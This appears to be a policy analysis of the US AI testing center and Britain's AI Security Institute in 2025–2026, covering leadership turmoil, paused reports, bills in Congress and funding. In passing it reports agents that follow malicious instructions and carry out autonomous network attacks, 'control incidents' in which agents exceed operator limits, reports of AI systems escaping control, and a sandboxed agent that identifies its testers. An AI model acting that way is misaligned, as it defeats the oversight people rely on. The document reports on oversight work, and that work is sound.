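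The United States was still a member of the network in July 2026, and the network's guide builds on a NIST document that the US center drafted. The US therefore has considerable influence on the technical content, even with Britain as coordinator. It is less certain that the center can maintain this influence, because it lost its director that month.

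## The US center from June 2025 to December 2026

Donald Trump was president throughout this period, so a change of party cannot explain what happened to the US center. Its first ten months under the name CAISI were fairly calm. In 2026 it lost two directors in three months, and White House officials stopped its public reports on AI models and became involved in running it. The trouble began when people around Trump started to worry about what new models could do, because several other offices then wanted influence over the testing.

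### The work that won support

Seven weeks after Howard Lutnick renamed the center, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it many tasks. The center was to test frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, look for back doors in rivals' systems, and publish evaluations, where appropriate, of how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions. *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), quotes another task, working with industry to include AI in incident response standards. Although the plan was not law, it came from Trump's White House, which made the center harder to dismiss as a Biden holdover.

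The center's evaluations of Chinese models became its most visible work. The first, published on 30 September 2025, covered DeepSeek's models. Among other weaknesses, it found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In November the center tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. DeepSeek V4, tested in April 2026, was stronger still, but it was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*.

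The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were less reassuring for the US government. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its hacking ability equal to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The center combines many tests into one scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points weaker has about a 9 percent chance.

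GLM-5.2 would help users develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The center also noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

Later that summer the American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reported. The institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks if directed to and given initial access. Lutnick publicized the result as evidence that the United States still led.

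This work has political advantages. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the center doesn't need a company's permission to test it, and American developers lose nothing when the results come out. The results also give Republicans a reason to support a body that Biden's administration founded. In a letter of 26 June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Budd praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

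The center's work with American developers also grew, though much less of it is public. In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST also lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy.

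### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. By 23 April the department had replaced him with Chris Fall.

In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction while he was still onboarding. The Washington Post's anonymous sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic.

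The accounts agree on the timing, since people often spend their first week on onboarding. They differ on who made the decision and why. The Post's version is more convincing because Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration, which had declared it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". According to MeriTalk, the Post also reported that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked at Anthropic. If so, the Commerce Department had filled the job without making sure the White House knew Burns's background.

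The episode also made the job harder to fill. Most people who understand frontier models in detail learned about them at the companies that build them. If having worked at a company that has fallen out of favor disqualifies a candidate, the center has fewer people to choose from, and candidates from the remaining companies have to consider whether theirs will also fall out of favor.

### Rivals for the testing work

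By then, different people were in charge of AI at the White House. David Sacks, who had championed deregulation, left in late March. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken over his role and that people saw them as more hands-on and more concerned with security. That spring, Anthropic had initially limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organizations that would use it to look for software flaws.

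The White House's greater focus on security brought the center competitors, even though the center tests models for hacking ability. In early May 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

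Trump's executive order of 2 June took a different approach but did not favor the center either. According to Budd's letter, it directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found signs of a continuing struggle over which agencies would lead the work, and warned that this struggle could undermine the order.

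A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was to continue testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

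There was a reasonable case for the pause. A public report on which model is best at hacking could help attackers choose one, and by June the models were much more dangerous than those the center had tested in 2024. But with the pause, the center lost its main way of showing Congress and the public that its work was useful.

The center's focus on weapons and hacking protected it in 2025, when the administration was removing anything that sounded like Biden's AI policy. In 2026 the same focus gave the NSA a strong claim to the work, because the NSA has far more money and expertise in cyber operations. Presenting an institute's work as security can protect it from politicians who dislike "AI safety", but it also puts the institute in competition with the security agencies.

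The week before the Journal's story, OpenAI had called for the center to be strengthened. Budd did not object to the classified program, but asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish "to the extent possible" and argued that it should work with the NSA.

### A summer without a permanent director

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and was advising the deputy commerce secretary before he joined the center, so he was a more conventional choice than Burns. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) noted that the resignation followed the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's new models. But Bennet reported that, according to a department official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary.

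That explanation is plausible for someone the department had to find within days. It also means the center had not had a director committed to the job long term since April, while other agencies were competing for its work.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director three weeks after he was sworn in as director of NIST. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The department had not named one by 8 November, nearly 16 weeks after the report. An acting head who also runs a large agency can keep a unit going but has less time to argue for it.

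The administration also left the center out of Gold Eagle, a cyber initiative it launched in July. In August, members of Congress started asking why the center had stopped releasing reports on the safety of certain AI systems, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Budd had raised the matter in June, and as a Republican he could do so without appearing to attack the president.

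### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and the center became CAISSI. NIST's general web page on its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists a revision date of 30 September. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that an internal State Department cable extended the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged.

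The exception for legal language matters to NIST because its duties come from statutes that use the term "artificial intelligence". The center's list of tasks survived almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The most noticeable difference is that "innovation" now comes before "standards" in the title.

The new name can still cause confusion. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, whereas federal documents now use the term for AI of any kind. A foreign reader of a NIST draft on "SI-driven uplift" could easily think it concerns a future technology, when it is about testing the models people use now. The center also has to explain to foreign partners and new recruits that it is the same organization that published under two earlier names.

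### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (summarized in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

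A senior Commerce official also said in the story that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, in about April. That was the month the White House reportedly removed Burns, and two months before Cairncross reportedly helped to stop the reports. White House influence over the center was therefore well established by October, and Lutnick, the secretary responsible for the center, had invited it.

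AP's story of 8 November is consistent with this but describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP did not say which office, or whether the three officials had moved. It also called the center "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, which overstates the center's independence, because the center has always been part of NIST and the commerce secretary can direct its work.

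In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He also put Clayton in charge of coordinating federal work on AI. Neither AP nor Reuters described a role for the center in the Force. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center, but sent a statement saying that Trump had formally established the Force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

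On paper, the center now answers to NIST and the Commerce Department, but it also answers to Kratsios and Cairncross on at least some matters, and Clayton coordinates all of them. Clayton may rely mainly on the classified tests, which involve agencies he already oversees as intelligence director. The center's best prospect is probably to become the part of the system that works openly with companies and writes guidance for them. Its October guidance on AI incidents, written with the NSA and CISA, suggests this division of labor is possible.

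Critics of the White House arrangement told AP that it could politicize decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The evidence so far partly supports the critics. Since Lutnick's invitation, White House officials have reportedly removed a director over a past employer and stopped the center's reports, and its budget has not risen. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, though such evidence would be hard to find for tests the center never publishes. Proximity could still help the center if Clayton or Kratsios wants technical staff who understand frontier models and is willing to defend the center's budget. The New Deal agencies offer some support for this view, at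 least for a body's first few years.

### What the center still publishes

NIST and the center have regularly published documents since the reported pause in June, but almost none contain results on particular models. AP's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

The August draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers how to design tests for particular applications. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Six days before AP's story appeared, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. Both came from NIST, not specifically from the center.

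The center's own guidance, published by NIST, NSA and CISA as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The practices include monitoring for such behavior, checking that the monitors work, preserving evidence, shutting the activity down, strengthening containment before restarting the agent, notifying the government, and sharing information with the public.

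Lutnick's June 2025 mandate dropped tests for models acting on their own, but the subject returned within 16 months as security guidance, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The guidance did not use the old vocabulary. It also advised companies to make information about incidents public, which seems inconsistent with the pause on publishing the center's own test results.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What it contains |
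|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 | Results on a Chinese model |
| 9 June | (The Wall Street Journal reports the pause) | |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Results on a Chinese model |
| Summer | Joint test of Kimi K3 with the British institute | Results on a Chinese model |
| 7 August | NIST's draft framework for evaluating AI systems | Methods |
| October | Incident guidance with the NSA and CISA | Guidance for developers |
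| 2 November | NIST's report on its incident workshop | Views of participants |
| 24 November | Draft SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift | Methods |

The two summer reports show that the pause was not total. The center finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Either the instruction never covered Chinese models or officials made an exception for them. The letter from Budd, who had specifically praised those reports, may have helped, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that it did.

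The exception for reports on Chinese models doesn't fit the security explanation well. A hacker can download a Chinese open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, which is much harder with an American model that runs only on its developer's computers. If the only worry had been helping attackers, the reports on Chinese models should have been the first to stop. A more likely reason for the exception is that these reports were politically useful.

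By autumn even these reports had stopped. In late November the top news item on the center's page was still the July assessment of GLM-5.2. AP's narrower statement, that the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed, therefore fits the situation in November. NIST's draft SP 2400-801, open for comment until 22 February 2027, does not contradict that statement because it contains methods and no results.

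### The six measures in December 2026

The center still exists as a unit of NIST, though moving its senior officials to the White House would put part of its leadership outside the agency.

It has had three names in three years, though only the change of 2025 was a judgment on the center itself.

The center's written mandate is at least as broad as it was in June 2025, and the incident guidance shows that in practice it can work on loss of control again. It is no longer the obvious place in government to test frontier models for hacking ability, a position it never held by law.

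The center's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to AP. Congress has not yet decided whether to write the center or its funding into law.

The center's staff and leadership are weaker than in June 2025. AP reported departures but not how many, and Raman was still doing two jobs when the story appeared. A new permanent director would help only if the White House let that person hire staff from the companies whose models the center tests.

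The center's freedom to publish has declined the most. It can release methods and advice, and until the summer it could also release results on Chinese models. Under Biden, it published joint evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models within about a year of its founding. All five model assessments it has released under Trump, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3, were of Chinese models.

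## Attempts in Congress to write the US center into law

Congress funds the US center but has never established it in law, so a commerce secretary could still close it. Since 2024, members of both parties have tried to pass a law establishing the center, with support from the largest AI companies, but they have not yet succeeded.

### The bills of 2024

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. It would have authorized the institute to develop voluntary standards and tests. It would also have authorized new testbeds at the national laboratories, prize competitions and a coalition with allies on AI standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote, according to MeriTalk.

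In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a narrower bill in September 2024 to set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST, and the Science Committee approved it the same month. House Republicans were therefore already willing to keep the institute without "safety" in its name nine months before Lutnick removed the word.

In October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote to congressional leaders asking them to pass a bill before the end of the year. A voluntary testing body suited both of the letter's organizers, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted more AI rules, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for an industry that mostly wanted fewer.

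By December 2024, the bills' only realistic chance was to be added to the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes that bill every year, and its leaders usually add unrelated measures only if the senior members of the relevant committees agree. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that a few Senate Republicans objected to the AI measure, among them Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, and the final bill left it out. The unpassed bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

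### The Senate bill of February 2026

Cantwell and Young tried again on 26 February 2026 with the same two cosponsors, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would add the center to NIST's founding statute under the name Lutnick gave it.

The center's mission under this bill is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its 17 listed functions include cataloging existing tests, helping agencies run their own evaluations, and keeping a list of priority occupations for AI training. The center would assess AI systems using only public or volunteered information. The bill gives it no new enforcement power, no director of its own and no budget figure, but it also sets no end date.

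One clause the senators wrote would let companies decide which of the material they submit is confidential, and only the company and the center could then see it. The clause would matter more now than when it was written. It might have kept confidential material from the White House officials who have since become involved in running the center, and it would also make joint testing with the National Security Agency harder.

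The Software & Information Industry Association endorsed the bill and complained that NIST lacked resources, in a collection of supportive statements published by Senator Todd Young's office (*Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, and there is no sign of a vote on it since.

### A unanimous vote in the House

Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026, nine days after news broke of the pause in the center's public reports. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0.

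The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee worked from, focuses much more on testing than the Senate bill does. The center would have to evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with companies, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It could do this work in classified form. The text denies the center any regulatory power and bars governments at every level from using what a company shares to regulate that company.

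The bill would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The last lines of the text still list the new section as the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", apparently by mistake. The administration has changed the name again, to CAISSI, so passing the bill would now give the center a fourth name.

The bill's supporters disagreed mainly about funding. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Keeping the lower figure made a unanimous vote easier to get. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favored a higher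 figure but did not want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill".

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on hiring. The bill lets the commerce secretary hire technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, but it caps these hires at 15. The cap applies to appointments "under this subsection", and the subsection also covers ordinary staff, so an unfriendly secretary could try to apply it to everyone hired under the new law. The center had about 30 employees in January 2025.

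The House Science Committee's record of the session shows that members voted to expand the center's duties to include standards for AI agents and research on how to interpret models. They also adopted an amendment by the Democrat George Whitesides on assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. Lutnick had dropped a version of that task in June 2025. The Democrat Valerie Foushee withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments, which differed greatly from the security work that Republicans had agreed to support.

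### The price of state preemption

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan also released a much larger proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026). It would turn the center into something close to a regulator.

The draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways. The center would license independent organizations to audit these developers, review the audits, receive reports of serious incidents, and refer violations to the attorney general. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each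 violation.

In exchange, the federal government would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The center's section of the draft would also expire after three years. Companies would get a single set of rules for a trial period, and safety advocates would get audits and a stronger center for about the same period.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group quoted in the headline matter of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

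None of these objections concerned the center. Every member who voted on the stand-alone bill three weeks later supported it, whereas the Senate had almost unanimously rejected a freeze on state AI laws in 2025. Combining the two could defeat the center, because members who support it but want to keep their states' laws would have to vote against both.

Combining the center with preemption also weakens the case for passing the center alone. Preemption needs Democratic votes, and its supporters have little else to offer in exchange, so passing the center separately would leave them with less to bargain with. Obernolte moved a separate center bill in June, which suggests that he did not want to hold it back to win those votes, but party leaders decide what reaches the floor and may disagree.

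On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It keeps the audits and incident reports. It also continues the dispute over state law, since it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

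### Permission to spend and money to spend

The dispute over $20 million or $100 million was about authorization, a law that permits a body to exist and caps its funding. Congress provides the money through a separate appropriation each year. A body can have one without the other. The US center has received money since its founding without an authorizing law, while the Office of Technology Assessment still had its statute when Congress stopped its funding in 1995.

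For fiscal year 2026, Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the center, so NIST could legally spend less. That maximum is half of what the committee's bill would authorize for each later year, and a tenth of the figure in Obernolte's amendment and in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The committee's bill would authorize $120 million over the six years it covers, while funding at the 2026 rate would total at most $60 million.

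MeriTalk reported that the White House asked to cut NIST's overall budget for 2026 by $325 million from its 2025 level, complaining that NIST had funded work that advanced "a radical climate agenda". The responsible House subcommittee proposed a total of $1.28 billion instead. But for 2027 the House bill would give NIST about $1 billion, a cut of $160 million from 2026 according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026).

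That cut is 16 times the center's appropriation. It could leave the center's own funding intact, but every NIST laboratory would be looking for money at the same time, and one House committee would be trying to double the center's funding ceiling while another cut NIST's budget.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would let the center charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses, and spend them "without further appropriation", so that money would not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. Similar authority would have protected the Office of Technology Assessment when Congress defunded it in 1995. The fees could only cover the center's costs, though, and the draft says the director "may" collect them, so a director who wanted a smaller center could choose not to.

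### What the bills would bind

| | Senate bill, February | House committee bill, June | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | None for the center | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Director | No separate post | Commerce secretary appoints, no fixed term | Commerce secretary appoints, no fixed term |
| Tests of American models | General duty to assess AI systems | Required | Required |
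| Publication of results | Not required | Director may publish | Summaries of audit findings required |
| Experts on special pay | NIST's cap rises from 15 to 30 | 15 for the center | No cap |
| Authorized funding | No sum for the center | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Status | Referred to Senate Commerce | Approved by committee, no floor vote recorded | Never introduced whole; parts became the FRONTIER Act |

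Any of these texts would stop a commerce secretary from closing the center just by announcing it. The two House texts would also require the center to keep testing American models, the work the administration has been least willing to show the public. Lewis found that agencies created by law tend to last longer, so enacting one of these texts should improve the center's chances of lasting.

The House committee's bill would protect little else. Had it been law since January 2026, the White House could still have pushed out Collin Burns after four days, because the bill gives the director no fixed term. It sets a three-month deadline for appointing the first director but none for replacing one. Officials could still have paused the center's reports, because the bill permits publication but doesn't require it. The bill also doesn't prevent senior staff from moving to the White House.

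The center also could not publish information a company provides without the company's consent. It is unclear how far this would cover test results, rather than just the documents and access behind them, and a developer with an embarrassing result would argue that it covers them. The rule would not restrict reports on Chinese open-weight models, so the center would probably keep publishing on those and staying quiet about American ones.

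A president could also shrink the center's work through the definition of "covered" AI systems, the only ones that must be tested. NIST's director would define the term, acting through the center's director and in coordination with the White House science office and the intelligence director. Under a narrow definition, the testing requirement would remain but would not apply to most models.

The bill would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions might have given the center a place in the Gold Eagle cyber initiative. The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress each year on the center's budget, its staffing gaps and the dangerous capabilities it expects to see, so Congress could at least find out when the center was in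 trouble.

Setting the center's name in law would give it some protection, but not much. In September 2025 Trump authorized the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title, because only Congress could change its legal name, and an administration could do the same with a small center at NIST. An appropriation does not guarantee spending either. That year the administration withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, and the Supreme Court allowed it to do so while the litigation continued.

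The end dates matter most for durability, because an unsympathetic president could wait for the law to expire instead of persuading Congress to repeal it. If Congress passed the committee's bill in spring 2027, it would expire in spring 2032. The draft's version, passed at the same time, would expire in spring 2030, a little over a year after the next president takes office.

### The Congress that sits from January 2027

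None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. The American Institute of Physics' tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the June committee vote as the last action on the House bill. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported little movement. The bills will all lapse on 3 January unless leaders attach one to must-pass legislation in the last weeks of the session.

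Cruz, the main obstacle in 2024, will then lose much of his power because he will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, its senior Democrat and the Senate bill's cosponsor, is in line to replace him. She has also proposed a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, so she may want much more than her February bill provides.

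A Democratic majority could recreate the problem of preemption in another form if it adds liability, child safety or mandatory testing to a bill on the center. Republicans who voted for the bill in June would then have a reason to vote against it. On the day Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers. By WilmerHale's count, the Democrats will have 55 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take the votes of 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives.

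A bill limited to the center would have better prospects. Trump's AI Action Plan relies on the center, and the House text gives the center no power to regulate, so the bill doesn't conflict with the president's opposition to "robust regulation". The Democrats could restore the $100 million, lift the hiring cap and replace "may" with "shall" in the clause on publication. The last change is the most likely to provoke the White House, which would lose control over what the public learns about American models.

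The quickest option is to use the annual spending bills instead of a separate law. Democrats will write the bills for fiscal year 2028, and they could change the wording of the center's funding from "up to" to "not less than" a given sum, or require it to publish its evaluations as a condition of the funding. Trump would have to sign or veto the whole spending bill, and closing much of the government over a few million dollars at NIST would be hard to explain. But the provision would last only a year, so the center's supporters would have to get it renewed annually.

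## The UK institute under Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

Britain's institute also has no statutory basis, and no British government has introduced a bill to give it one. It has still lasted through three prime ministers and a change of governing party, and now has more money and a much more direct line to the prime minister than it had at the start.

### Labour takes over a Conservative project

Rishi Sunak had made AI safety a personal cause, and the institute was only eight months old when Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024. But Labour had objected that the institute was too weak. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, told the BBC that the party would replace the voluntary arrangement for sharing test results with a statutory code. Its June manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".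 The King's Speech in July, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. That November Kyle, by then science and technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would make the companies' testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body outside the department.

In the meantime Labour kept the institute's name, staff, host department and voluntary agreements, though it dropped some other Conservative plans for AI. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and said its predecessors had never set aside the money. The institute cost a small fraction of that, and Labour wanted it to do more.

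Parliament never passed the promised law. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to give the institute their largest models for testing, but had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported that Kyle now preferred a broader bill in the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety.

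Copyright was by far the harder subject. Members of the House of Lords had spent the spring trying to make AI companies disclose which works they train on, and ministers had resisted. Combining the two subjects would bring that dispute, which had nothing to do with testing, into a narrow bill about a handful of companies. Kyle moved to another department that September. By November 2026 Britain still had no such law, and human rights groups were pressing the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, for one.

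The government had a reasonable case for delaying the law. Nearly all the leading developers are American or belong to American companies, and they share models with the institute by choice. If Britain tried to compel them, they could release their models there later or not at all. But without the law, Britain could not force a company to keep sharing.

The delay also left the institute as a directorate inside a ministry, so a secretary of state could redefine its purpose without asking Parliament.

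### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit ended, and said the institute's work "won't change". He was more specific ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, writing that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" (Kyle, 2025). It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

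Kyle also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office, and told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The instruction on testing came a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled Western governments with a cheap and capable open model. The letter also listed the institute's partners in defense and cybersecurity, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

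Loss of control remained part of the institute's work. Near the end of the letter, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* and told Onwurah that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Four months later, Howard Lutnick dropped the equivalent work in the US.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, and warned that a range of harms could go unaddressed. In his letter, Kyle named two initiatives that would deal with bias instead, but they were a limited replacement. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was a grant competition that had offered up to £400,000 in total when it opened in 2023, while the institute's budget for the coming year was £66 million.

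Kyle defended the new name by saying that it matched what the public expected of such a body, though he offered no evidence for this. He also said, correctly, that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. Ministers could also have argued that bias mostly arises when a bank or employer uses a system, that existing equality law covers those cases, and that the institute's weapons and hacking specialists are the wrong people to investigate them.

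Kyle's mention of freedom of speech is harder to explain, because the subject had never been a prominent part of the institute's work. Excluding it changed that work very little, but it distanced the institute from the accusation of censorship that American conservatives had attached to "AI safety". Washington was probably one of the intended audiences.

The institute's publications support Kyle's claim of continuity better than his critics might have expected. In February 2024 it reported that an image generator answered a request for a poor white person with mostly non-white faces. After Kyle's letter, a study like that was outside its remit. But other work on social harms continued. In 2025 the institute's researchers and academic colleagues published an experiment with nearly 77,000 people on how well chatbots change political opinions. Manipulation is easier than discrimination to present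 as a threat to democracy, and so as a security matter.

The AI Security Institute expanded its research on models acting on their own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* included simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers or greatly speed up AI development. In April 2026 the institute described a test in which an AI agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, worked out which organization was running the test and identified one of the human operators. The institute also funds outside research on alignment, which means getting models to act as their developers intend. According to the institute, this fund, the Alignment Project, had reached £27 million and chosen 60 projects by February 2026.

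The institute also kept reporting on American models after its name changed. In May 2024 it had published results on five models without identifying them. Late that year it published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it ran with its American counterpart. It has continued to name models since the change, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it assessed in spring 2026. Under Trump, the US center has published assessments only of Chinese models.

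### Burnham brings the institute closer

Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and changed the institute's position within four days. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who led the Vaccines Taskforce during the pandemic. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would lead its work and attend Cabinet.

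The taskforce's main concerns are economic growth and better public services. The announcement mentioned the institute in one sentence near the end. It moved responsibility for the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also includes the taskforce and 10 Downing Street. Burnham was reorganizing the ministries at the same time and had created an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the institute had gone there, it would have been a small unit in a ministry that mainly helps companies grow. In late November, the page on the institute's website for the letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, still placed the institute in the old science department.

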